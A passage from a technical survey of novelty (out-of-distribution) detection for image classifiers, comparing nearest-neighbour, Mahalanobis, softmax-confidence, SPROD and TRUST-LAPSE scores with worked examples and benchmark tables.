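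Credibility was lower than softmax confidence in every row, but this alone doesn't show that it detects novelty better, because the two scores have different scales. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence was almost always above 80%, while credibility was often much lower, especially on SVHN. The averages also don't show how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, which AUROC or FPR95 would measure.

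On ordinary images, softmax confidence also looked better calibrated than credibility. Papernot and McDaniel grouped the test images by score and plotted the accuracy of each group. With a perfectly calibrated score, 80% of the predictions that score 0.8 would be right. Softmax confidence came closer to this ideal on all three datasets, but Papernot and McDaniel noted that it gave nearly every image a high score, whereas credibility scores were spread over more of the range.

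A simpler explanation is that a p-value isn't a probability of being right. If there are no ties, the p-values of true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one ordinary image in ten has a true-label p-value below 0.1 even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Sitawarin and Wagner's results on MNIST fit this explanation. When they rejected all predictions with a credibility below 0.1, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98.83% to 91.15%. The rejected predictions therefore included correct ones for 7.68% of the test set. The method had mislabelled only 1.17% of the test set, so more than 86% of the rejected predictions were right. A viewer who took a credibility of 0.05 to mean "probably wrong" would usually be mistaken.

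Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In the examples they show from MNIST and SVHN, the official label was either wrong, as with a 4 labelled as a 9, or debatable. Such a search could help clean a dataset, although they found no wrong labels in GTSRB.

Sitawarin and Wagner found that low credibility did not reliably identify images deliberately altered to cause errors, although Papernot and McDaniel had also hoped it would.

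### The photograph labelled "basketball"

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a suspected bias. Earlier researchers had found that a widely used ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and had suggested that his skin colour might have influenced the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel used the same type of network to find the ten training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph at the last hidden layer. These images showed seven Black and three white basketball players. The ball in them looked much like the football and was often in the air near the top of the frame.

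Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the football out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the ten nearest images of that class all showed white tennis players. These images also had green backgrounds like the one in the photograph, and the players were dressed in white with a hand raised. They concluded that the position and appearance of the ball had contributed to the original prediction, perhaps in addition to skin colour.

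Cropping out the ball changed the label, which is the best evidence that the ball influenced the classification. The neighbours helped identify what to crop, but they couldn't have established the ball's role alone, because they also shared skin colour, clothing and arm position with the photograph. The nearest "racket" images were all of white players, which a score would not have shown, although ten pictures are too few to characterise the whole class.

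Papernot and McDaniel chose these ten images from the predicted class, so the images wouldn't explain a credibility score, which depends on how many neighbours have other labels. A fair display would include those neighbours, their count at each layer, and the usual count for calibration images. Whether the neighbours shown helped produce the network's prediction is a separate question.

### When distant neighbours agree

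A search for the 75 nearest images always returns 75 images, however far away they are. Credibility depends only on their labels, so it can be high for an image that is unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, and the program uses straight-line distance at one layer. Cats lie between 0 and 5, and hundreds of dogs lie between 10 and 20. A new image at 1,000 is far from both groups, but its 75 nearest neighbours are all dogs. Its nonconformity for "dog" is 0, the lowest possible value, so its credibility is 1. But the trust score gives almost no support for "dog", because the nearest cat is 995 away and the nearest dog is 980 away, a ratio of about 1.02.

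Cosine similarity, which Papernot and McDaniel used, causes a related problem because it ignores vector length. If most dog images have vectors pointing in roughly the same direction as the fox's, as the average dog did in the earlier example, the fox's neighbours will be dogs and its credibility will be high, however long its vector is.

Checking every layer offers some protection, because a novel image gets full credibility only if its neighbours share the predicted label at every layer. The low averages for letters and CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that this is uncommon, at least for images so different from digits. A fox among dogs is a harder case, because it may resemble them in fur, colour and outline at every layer.

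Later versions often use a single layer, which saves computation but gives up this protection. In *DANCE*, Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026) tested a one-layer version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on 11 image collections, using CLIP embeddings adapted to each task. They used it for conformal prediction, with the target that its sets of labels contain the true label 95% of the time. The sets contained it 96.7% of the time but held 7.50 labels on average. Their own method, also called DANCE, reached 96.3% with an average of 4.96 labels. Within individual classes, the one-layer version had the smallest average deviation from the 95% target, at 5.27 percentage points compared with 5.36 for DANCE. They searched for neighbours among the calibration images themselves, which forfeits the strict guarantee of conformal prediction, but a check with separate images gave closely matching results.

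DANCE combines two scores. One records how far down the list of neighbours a label first appears, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in sparse regions it can count distant, irrelevant neighbours as relevant. The other uses the distances from the image's nearest neighbour to the image's other neighbours. Neither score directly uses the distance from the new image to the training data, so DANCE doesn't solve the problem of the image at 1,000.

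Other methods use distances instead of counting labels. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) divides the average distance to the nearest images with the candidate label by the average distance to the nearest images with other labels, much like an inverted trust score, and converts the ratio to a p-value. With straight-line distance, the image at 1,000 would have a ratio near 1 and therefore a low p-value, since ordinary dogs usually have much lower ratios. But CONFINE uses cosine distance, so it still ignores the length of the embedding. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives each training image a vote for its own label, with a weight that depends on its distance. If the weights shrink with distance and are not rescaled to add up to 1, a remote image gets little support for any label.

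*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses absolute distance. It measures how far a new image is from its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then computes the share of correctly classified validation images that were farther from theirs. For the image at 1,000, that share would be close to 0, even though all its neighbours are dogs. The method puts softmax confidence on the same scale so that it can combine the two. Vellore and Jha warn that keeping only correctly classified images in a calibration set breaks exchangeability, so the share still measures how unusual the distance is, but without the conformal guarantee on false alarms.

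## Novelty as distance from the training images

An image far from everything in the reference set can still have a trust score of 2 or a credibility of 1, because the trust score is a ratio of distances and credibility is based on label counts. A novelty score is based on the distance itself and ignores the predicted class. Under Premise 2, a large distance is evidence of novelty. A viewer who is reassured by a row of similar pictures is treating a small distance as evidence against novelty.

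### Three kinds of unfamiliar image

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, present a benchmark that compares about 40 novelty detectors under the same conditions. They found no exact definition of novelty in earlier work, so they proposed one. It applies to a source of images, not to a single image. A new source is out-of-distribution if, for every δ below 1, there is a region D with

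P_new(D) > δ and P_train(D) < ε for every ε > 0.

A new source of images is out-of-distribution when some region contains nearly all of the new source and essentially none of the training source. Each point in the region is an image paired with its correct label. Photographs of foxes are out-of-distribution for the cat-dog classifier because its training source never produces an image whose correct label is "fox".

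Read literally, the definition also covers pencil drawings of dogs if all the training pictures are photographs, since that source never yields a drawing either. But in practice Zhang and colleagues define novelty by the classifier's list of labels, so they count such drawings as in-distribution because "dog" is on the list. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), let the choice of distribution depend on the application.

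The system should always reject the prediction for a new class, such as the fox, because every available label is wrong. It should also always reject predictions for meaningless input, such as random static or a photograph taken with the lens cap on, for the same reason.

An image of a known class with a changed appearance is the hard case. Zhang and colleagues argue for accepting such images, because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and a system that rejects it gains nothing from a classifier that can handle blur. But their own results show that a classifier often gets such images wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 54.4% when they added corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and a newer set of ordinary photographs, all showing known classes.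 That figure covers the whole mixture, so accuracy on the added images alone must have been lower still.

An operator who only wants correct labels would therefore reject many of these images because their labels are probably wrong, not because the objects are new. It seems best to let a drawn dog pass the novelty check and use a separate error score to check its label, as in the two-step system of Li, Sha and colleagues. No sharp line separates such images from meaningless input. The corrupted images come in five levels of severity, and a picture in which nobody can make out the dog is no more useful than static.

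### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure how far a new image is from its k-th nearest training image. Their program computes the embedding of every training image once and divides each embedding by its own length, so that all of them have length 1. It does the same for the new image, sorts the training embeddings by Euclidean distance from it, and returns the k-th distance:

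r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the new image's embedding and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest normalised training embedding. The system rejects the image if r_k exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set this threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which requires no novel images.

Dividing each embedding by its length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in one test on ImageNet. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than novel ones, and long vectors are farther apart than short ones at the same angle. Two vectors 10 degrees apart are 3.5 units from each other if both have length 20, but only 0.9 if both have length 5. Without normalisation, familiar images could therefore look more isolated than novel ones.

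A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single stray training image. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The k-th distance also gives an estimate of how densely the training images surround the new one. If k of the n training images lie within a distance r_k, the density there is roughly

k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

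where m is the number of entries in an embedding and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A short distance means a high density, even if the data have an irregular shape.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training data instead of searching it. Their program computes the average embedding μ_c of each class c. It then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, using each training image's deviation from the average of its own class. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

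min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues report the negative of this number, so that high values mean familiar. They use the original embeddings, without normalising them.

They justify the method by a link to softmax. If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They infer that a softmax classifier's embeddings might be Gaussian, but other distributions can produce the same probabilities. Sun and colleagues tested a network's embeddings statistically and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. With a large sample, even small departures from a Gaussian lead to rejection, so the approximation could still be useful.

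Lee and colleagues made two additions to the Mahalanobis score. Before scoring an image, their program slightly changes its pixels to bring it closer to the nearest class average. They found that this separates familiar from novel images better. The program also computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as novel images. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.9% and an FPR95 of 67.5%. The plain Mahalanobis score had 93.9% and 45.5%, and the version with both additions had 99.1% and 3.6%.

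### The two detectors on the same points

Suppose another cat-dog network produces two-number embeddings, and the reference set has four images of each animal. The dogs are at (4, 3), (8, 6), (4, −3) and (8, −6). The first two are side views and the last two are front views. The cats are at (−4, 3), (−8, 6), (−4, −3) and (−8, −6).

For the nearest-neighbour detector, normalisation moves both side views of dogs to (0.8, 0.6) and both front views to (0.8, −0.6). The cats move to (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest of these eight points.

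The Mahalanobis detector uses (6, 0) as the average dog and (−6, 0) as the average cat. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 22.5, and the two are uncorrelated. For an ordinary new dog at (7, 5), the squared distance to the average dog is 1²/4 + 5²/22.5 = 1.36, so the distance is 1.17.

| New image | Embedding | After normalisation | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance to nearest class mean |
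|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (7, 5) | (0.81, 0.58) | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Car | (0, 12) | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 3.92 |
| Fox | (6, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Very blurred dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 2.60 |

With thresholds of 0.3 and 2, both detectors accept the ordinary dog and reject the car, but only the Mahalanobis detector accepts the fox. The fox lies exactly at the average dog, in the gap between side views and front views, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and this detector rates it as more typical than any real dog. The nearest-neighbour detector rejects the fox because no training image is nearby.

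They also disagree on the blurred dog, but with the verdicts reversed. Its embedding points the same way as those of the side views but is shorter, because the network found only faint features. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the image looks perfectly familiar. The Mahalanobis detector rejects the image because it keeps the length. Which answer is better depends on whether the blurred dog is still recognisable.

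### Images that could accompany each score

The nearest-neighbour detector supplies real training images, but its score depends on only one of them, the k-th nearest. With k at 1,000, the few nearest images a viewer would normally see don't determine the score. A smaller reference set allows a smaller k. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, with k reduced to 10, worked as well as the full set. A program could then show all ten neighbours and mark the tenth as the one that sets the score. Sun and colleagues also found that averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance, and with an average, every image shown contributes to the score.

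The search ignores labels, so the neighbours of an image classified as "dog" may include cats. If the display showed only dogs, users would not see this. They might also think the novelty score supports the label, when the score would be the same whatever the classifier predicted.

The Mahalanobis detector compares an image with an average, which is not itself a picture. An engineer could show the training image closest to the average. In the example, the fox is 0 units from the average dog and every training dog is at least 1.18 units from it, so the viewer would see a side or front view of a dog that had little to do with the fox's score. Neither detector measures the counterfactual distance, which is how much an image would have to change to receive a different label.

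### Results for near-OOD and far-OOD images

Sun and colleagues compared the two detectors on the same networks. They used five collections of novel images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, mostly of scenes and textures. They also tried supervised contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes embeddings of different classes apart.

| Training data and network | Training method | Mahalanobis: AUROC / FPR95 | Nearest neighbours: AUROC / FPR95 |
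|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 86.5% / 37.9% | 94.6% / 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Contrastive | 97.2% / 16.5% | 97.9% / 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 55.5% / 87.4% | 84.4% / 54.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 80.1% / 63.2% | 90.9% / 38.5% |

The nearest-neighbour detector did better on average in every row, with by far its largest lead on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption becomes less plausible with a thousand varied classes. The Mahalanobis detector did better on some individual datasets. With standard training on CIFAR-10, it accepted only 9.2% of SVHN images, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but it accepted 83.5% of Places365 scenes, compared with 47.8%.

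Few of these novel images were close to the training classes. The OpenOOD benchmarks separate near-OOD from far-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which covers 980 other categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes and the same novel images.

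The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report. Their FPR95 figures are in an online table. The ASH method removes many of a network's weaker activations before the network computes the logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: near / far | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18: near / far | ImageNet, ResNet-50: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
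| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on ImageNet's near-OOD images. The version that combines layers did even worse, at 49.7%, and on CIFAR-10 it reached only 60.4% for near-OOD and 73.9% for far-OOD images. These results are far below the 99.1% that Lee and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' paper among those that used test images to choose settings, whereas OpenOOD uses separate validation images whose classes don't appear in the test. This difference may explain part of the gap.

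On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector was 5 points better than softmax confidence for far-OOD images, which are easy to distinguish from the training images, and 5 points worse for near-OOD ones. ASH had the best result of these four methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every case.

Near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD images on ImageNet partly because of how the benchmark was built. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it is hard to say which new classes are similar to them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections of novel images by how hard they were to detect. For the CIFAR benchmarks they sorted by content, which is a fairer test, and the gap was smaller. On CIFAR-100 it reversed for softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 80.3% for near-OOD images and 77.8% for far-OOD images.

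All these tests use ordinary photographs as the familiar images. When Zhang and colleagues also counted corrupted and restyled images of known classes as familiar, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10%. For softmax confidence, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. The detectors evidently respond to changes in style as well as to new classes, so a large distance may mean only that a familiar object looks different.

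### Detectors built on large pretrained encoders

The encoder can matter more than the choice of distance. Sun and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer they fine-tuned on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 was 7.3%, compared with 59.8% for the ResNet-50 with standard training. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 was 17.6%, compared with 97.0%. The transformer's earlier training on other images probably helped. Its design is unlikely to be the whole reason for the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers trained only on ImageNet.

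Zhang and colleagues also compared two large pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, with a network of the same size trained on ImageNet alone, using softmax confidence and the largest logit as scores. DINOv2 with a simple classification layer had a higher AUROC than that network in every setting, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

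A strong encoder did not fully solve novelty detection for similar classes in a 2026 plankton test by Chen and colleagues. The network used DINOv2 but was still highly confident about many unknown classes.

Pretraining also complicates the meaning of "novel". An encoder trained on a huge general collection has probably processed many images of foxes, so a fox is new to the cat-dog classifier but not to the encoder. This should help the encoder separate foxes from dogs, but it also means good results on everyday objects may not carry over to objects missing from the encoder's own training data.

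### How much a small distance reassures

Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, rejecting images with a large k-th distance is equivalent to rejecting those with a low estimated probability of being familiar. One assumption is that novel images are spread evenly over the parts of latent space where familiar images are rare and never fall where familiar images are common. This excludes near-OOD images, such as a fox that falls among the dogs, so the theorem can't justify premise 2 for them.

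On the standard ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 54.7% of novel ones. If 10% of the images a system receives are novel, then about 50% of those it rejects as too far from the training images are novel, as are 6% of those it accepts. A small distance therefore lowers the probability of novelty only from 10% to 6%, so a row of similar pictures is weak evidence that an image is familiar.

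Near-OOD classes weaken the reassurance further. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted an average of 11.1% of novel images across the five easier collections, but 38.8% of the images from CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector with the same training accepted 45.5% of the CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, for example, which may well lie close to CIFAR-10's trucks and cars. Feature collapse can also place images close together in latent space when they do not look alike.

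A small distance offers even less protection against errors on familiar images. If the classifier labels a Pomeranian "cat", the image may lie among the training images of cats and so get a low novelty score. The score doesn't depend on the label, so it would be just as low if the label were right. In the tests reported in *ShiftGuard*, distance was worse than softmax confidence at separating errors from correct predictions. OpenOOD penalizes a detector for rejecting a misclassified dog, because the image still counts as familiar.

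### Repairs for near-OOD images

Some training embeddings lie unusually far from the rest and can be close to those of novel images. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move these outliers inwards. For each entry of the embedding, they compute the average over the training images and the range around it that contains a chosen percentage of them. They then move any training value outside this range to the nearest edge. If the average is 2 and the range runs from −1 to 5, a value of 9 becomes 5. New images keep their original embeddings.

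The method lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.4%, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues got their best results by applying it to NNGuide, a detector that combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's own output. Averaged over five novel collections, AUROC rose from 92.9% to 93.7% and FPR95 fell from 27.9% to 25.3%. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 98.15% to 98.27% and FPR95 fell from 9.6% to 8.7%.

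These gains are modest and don't extend to every kind of image. On textures, the combination wrongly accepted 20.4% of novel images, compared with 15.6% for plain nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a fix for near-OOD detection, but their near-OOD test set is iNaturalist, which Zhang and colleagues classify as far-OOD. Baseline results also differ between papers, so it is safer to compare methods within a single paper. Softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 29.7% on iNaturalist in the paper by Liu and colleagues and 55.0% in the paper by Sun and colleagues, although both used a ResNet-50.

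After the change, the stored embedding of a training photograph of a dog may be closer to the new image than the photograph's true embedding is. The program can still display the photograph, but the distance shown next to it is then only approximate.

Other repairs change the training or the score.

- AugMix trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. Combined with ASH, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result that Zhang and colleagues report.
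- A relative version of the Mahalanobis score takes into account how unusual an image is for the training data as a whole, not only for its nearest class. On ImageNet, also with a ResNet-50, it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 55.4% to 77.0%.
- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low confidence to a collection of known outliers. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 88.3%, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resembled one of the test collections. It brought no such advantage on far-OOD images.

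Peng, Wang and colleagues warn in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that a network trained with outliers from another collection may learn the general look of that collection instead of its classes. They therefore use unlabelled images that mix known and new classes. An unlabelled image of a dog still counts as in-distribution if dogs are a known class, so the detector has to find the new classes by their content.

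### Familiar backgrounds

A new object can also appear in a familiar setting. If most training photographs of dogs were taken on grass, the network may use grass as a sign of "dog", and a photograph of a cow on grass may be close to the dog photographs. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it occurs with the label in the training data but isn't part of the object.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 11 existing detectors on novel images that share misleading features with the training data. Three of their five datasets have two classes each. Waterbirds has land birds and water birds on matching backgrounds, and the novel images show backgrounds without birds. CelebA has faces labelled by hair colour, which is correlated with gender, and the novel images show bald men. UrbanCars has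 city and country cars, and the novel images show the usual surroundings without a car. Animals MetaCoCo has 24 known animals, and the novel images show two other animals in similar surroundings. The fifth dataset uses 100 ImageNet classes, and the novel images contain only a misleading feature, such as a bird feeder without a bird.

Zohrabi and colleagues also proposed their own three-stage detector, SPROD, which starts from the average normalised embedding of each class. Suppose most dogs appear on grass and most wolves on snow. The average dog embedding then reflects grass as well as dogs, so a dog on snow may be closer to the average wolf embedding.

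1. It computes one average per class, the initial prototype.
2. It classifies the training images by their nearest prototype. The dogs that end up as "wolf" get a separate average, and so do the dogs classified correctly.
3. It assigns every training dog to the nearer of these dog averages and recomputes both from their new members.

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest of all the averages. Nobody has to specify which backgrounds cause trouble, because the misclassified training images reveal them. One explanation for the gain is that extra averages allow a tighter threshold. If there is only one average dog, the threshold must be loose enough to admit dogs on snow. Adding a second average close to those dogs allows the threshold to be tightened, which excludes more novel images.

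The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for a ResNet-50 on each dataset.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% / 87.9% | 90.2% / 49.2% | 98.6% / 4.8% | 98.8% / 4.7% |
| CelebA | 46.0% / 98.7% | 57.8% / 96.0% | 54.5% / 94.4% | 61.6% / 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% / 97.3% | 91.8% / 39.0% | 91.1% / 42.5% | 97.4% / 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% / 83.8% | 62.9% / 93.0% | 79.7% / 79.9% | 82.1% / 70.1% |
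| ImageNet, 100 classes | 83.1% / 74.1% | 58.4% / 90.5% | 77.4% / 70.4% | 85.3% / 58.0% |
| Average | 61.9% / 88.4% | 72.2% / 73.5% | 80.3% / 58.4% | 85.0% / 49.1% |

Softmax confidence had an AUROC below 50% on CelebA and UrbanCars, so it tended to rank novel images as more familiar than real examples of the known classes. Distance was far more robust on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the object is missing. On the two datasets with many classes, distance lost most of this advantage, and the Mahalanobis detector did much worse than softmax confidence. The relative Mahalanobis score, which helped considerably with near-OOD images on ImageNet, did worse here than the original Mahalanobis score, with an average AUROC of 58.2% and an FPR95 of 91.6%.

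SPROD beat nearest neighbours by an average of 4.7 points in AUROC and 9.3 points in FPR95. FPR95 improved most on UrbanCars, and AUROC improved most on the 100 ImageNet classes. Neither changed much on Waterbirds, where nearest neighbours already did very well. On Animals MetaCoCo, the difference in FPR95 of about 10 points is uncertain because results varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of 12.0 points for SPROD and 10.9 for nearest neighbours.

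Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that use embeddings. This fits the idea that a network trained on biased data learns to rely on the background. Large pretrained encoders did well on this dataset. With CLIP's image encoder, SPROD reached an AUROC of 99.0%, and two detectors that compare images with text descriptions reached 98.4% and 98.6%. But those two don't learn from the biased training images, so their scores are weak evidence that they can resist a spurious feature.

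Even SPROD failed on CelebA, accepting 93.7% of the bald men, close to the 95% of familiar faces that the threshold is set to accept. If 10% of incoming images were novel, about 10% of the accepted ones would be too, so a small distance would be almost no evidence that a face belonged to a known class. The nearest training images might show men of similar age in similar poses, and a viewer would see a real likeness in everything except hair, the only feature that matters for the label.

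## The most similar and least similar images as an explanation

In the CelebA test, a bald man's nearest training images could resemble him in everything except hair. A viewer who sees only similar pictures has nothing to contrast them with, so some researchers also show dissimilar ones. Bhaskhar and colleagues' TRUST-LAPSE system scores each prediction of a working classifier and explains the score with the most and least similar images in the coreset.

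### The TRUST-LAPSE score

TRUST-LAPSE combines a distance with a similarity. The distance is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the new image's embedding to the nearest class average, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any image in the coreset. Bhaskhar and colleagues write it as

s_sim(x) = max over coreset images xᵢ of h(x)·h(xᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(xᵢ)‖)

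where h(x) is the embedding of x. The mistrust score is the product of the two:

s(x) = s_dist(x) · s_sim(x)

They describe the product as a logical "and" between the two measures. As written, the formula wrongly raises the mistrust score when the similarity rises. Suppose an ordinary dog has a distance of 2 and a similarity of 0.9, and a car has a distance of 4 and a similarity of 0.3. The dog's mistrust score is then 1.8 and the car's is only 1.2. Replacing the similarity with 1 minus the similarity gives 0.2 for the dog and 2.8 for the car, which is presumably what they intended. They normalise the two measures before multiplying when their ranges differ, and that step may reverse the similarity, but they give no formula for it. They also don't explain how they turn the mistrust score into the trust scores shown with their example images, where 0.97 is good.

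The size of the random coreset has little effect on the scores. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, AUROC was 85.4% with a coreset of 1% of the training images, 85.8% with 2%, 86.2% with 10% and 86.6% with all of them. On MNIST it rose only from 96.9% to 97.2%.

A small coreset is a bigger drawback when its images also serve as the explanation. Two percent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, or 100 per class, and the best match in the full training set has only a 1 in 50 chance of being among them, so the viewer will usually see a poorer match than the training data could supply. Also, if an embedding has 512 entries, as in a standard ResNet-18, 100 images are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix, and the matrix needs some correction before the program can compute the distance.

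### Results on images

Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as novel images. They compared TRUST-LAPSE with six other scores, four of which appear in the table. The uniformity score measures how far the class probabilities are from equal. Test-time dropout runs the image through the network ten times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The last column shows the share of familiar images also rejected when the threshold is set to reject 80% of novel ones. AUROCs are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

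| Score | AUROC | Familiar images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% (4.7) | 35.8% |
| Uniformity score | 77.5% (5.2) | 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 73.8% (3.9) | 47.7% |
| Test-time dropout | 71.6% (5.7) | 49.4% |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 81.4% (1.9) | 31.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the AUROC for images as 84.1%, but this report uses the 81.4% given in the results table. In *TRUST-LAPSE*, the first version of the paper, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) treated test-time dropout as the strongest competitor and claimed a lead of about 10 points. The later version correctly puts the lead over the best competitor at 3.9 points, although its abstract still has "over 10".

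A lead of 3.9 points is not very secure when the runner-up's results vary by 5.2. The competing scores also performed worse than in other papers. Lee and colleagues got much higher AUROCs for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance on the same pair of datasets, though with a larger network.

Test-time dropout did clearly better than TRUST-LAPSE when the novel images came from CIFAR-100, at 92.5% against 86.6%. Softmax confidence reached 85.2%. Dropout was also slightly ahead, at 97.6% against 97.2%, when a network trained on MNIST was given a mixture of letters, Japanese characters and clothing.

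TRUST-LAPSE beat its competitors by a wider margin on other kinds of data. Its AUROC was 73.9% for spoken words, 5.9 points above the best competitor, and 77.1% for detecting seizures in recordings of brain activity, 12.4 points above. It depended heavily on the encoder. With an audio network that classified only 75% of ordinary recordings correctly, instead of 85%, the scores of familiar and novel words overlapped so much that TRUST-LAPSE couldn't separate them.

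### New content and new sources

A novelty score can be high because an image shows something new or because it comes from a different camera or collection. Bhaskhar and colleagues tried to separate these causes, first with speech. They trained a network on spoken digits from one collection, and the network also classified digits from a second collection well. A good novelty score should therefore be low for digits from either collection and high for other words, such as "bird", even when they come from the first.

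TRUST-LAPSE had an AUROC of 73.9% on this test, compared with 67.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 64.4% for dropout and 62.1% for softmax confidence. Bhaskhar and colleagues then counted only digits from the first collection as familiar. A low AUROC is better here, because a high one means that the score depends on the source of a recording. Dropout had 82.1% and softmax confidence 81.8%, while TRUST-LAPSE had 50.6% and Mahalanobis distance 49.5%. Dropout and softmax confidence, which are based on the network's output, were therefore much better at detecting a new source than new words.

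For images, they trained a network on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, including automobiles and trucks, and tested it on other classes. They argue that a good score should flag airplanes and aquarium fish, but not pickup trucks and streetcars, because these overlap so much with the known vehicles. The table gives the AUROC when each class counts as novel.

| Score | Pickup truck (lower is better) | Streetcar (lower is better) | Airplane (higher is better) | Aquarium fish (higher is better) |
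|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.4% | 76.7% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Uniformity score | 69.8% | 76.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| Test-time dropout | 94.2% | 83.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 68.8% | 75.7% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

TRUST-LAPSE shows the desired pattern, but so does the uniformity score, which needs only the class probabilities and no reference images. It's also debatable whether streetcars belong on the familiar side. The label "truck" is right for a pickup truck, but a streetcar is neither a truck nor an automobile, and accepting it because it resembles them is the same mistake as accepting the fox as a dog.

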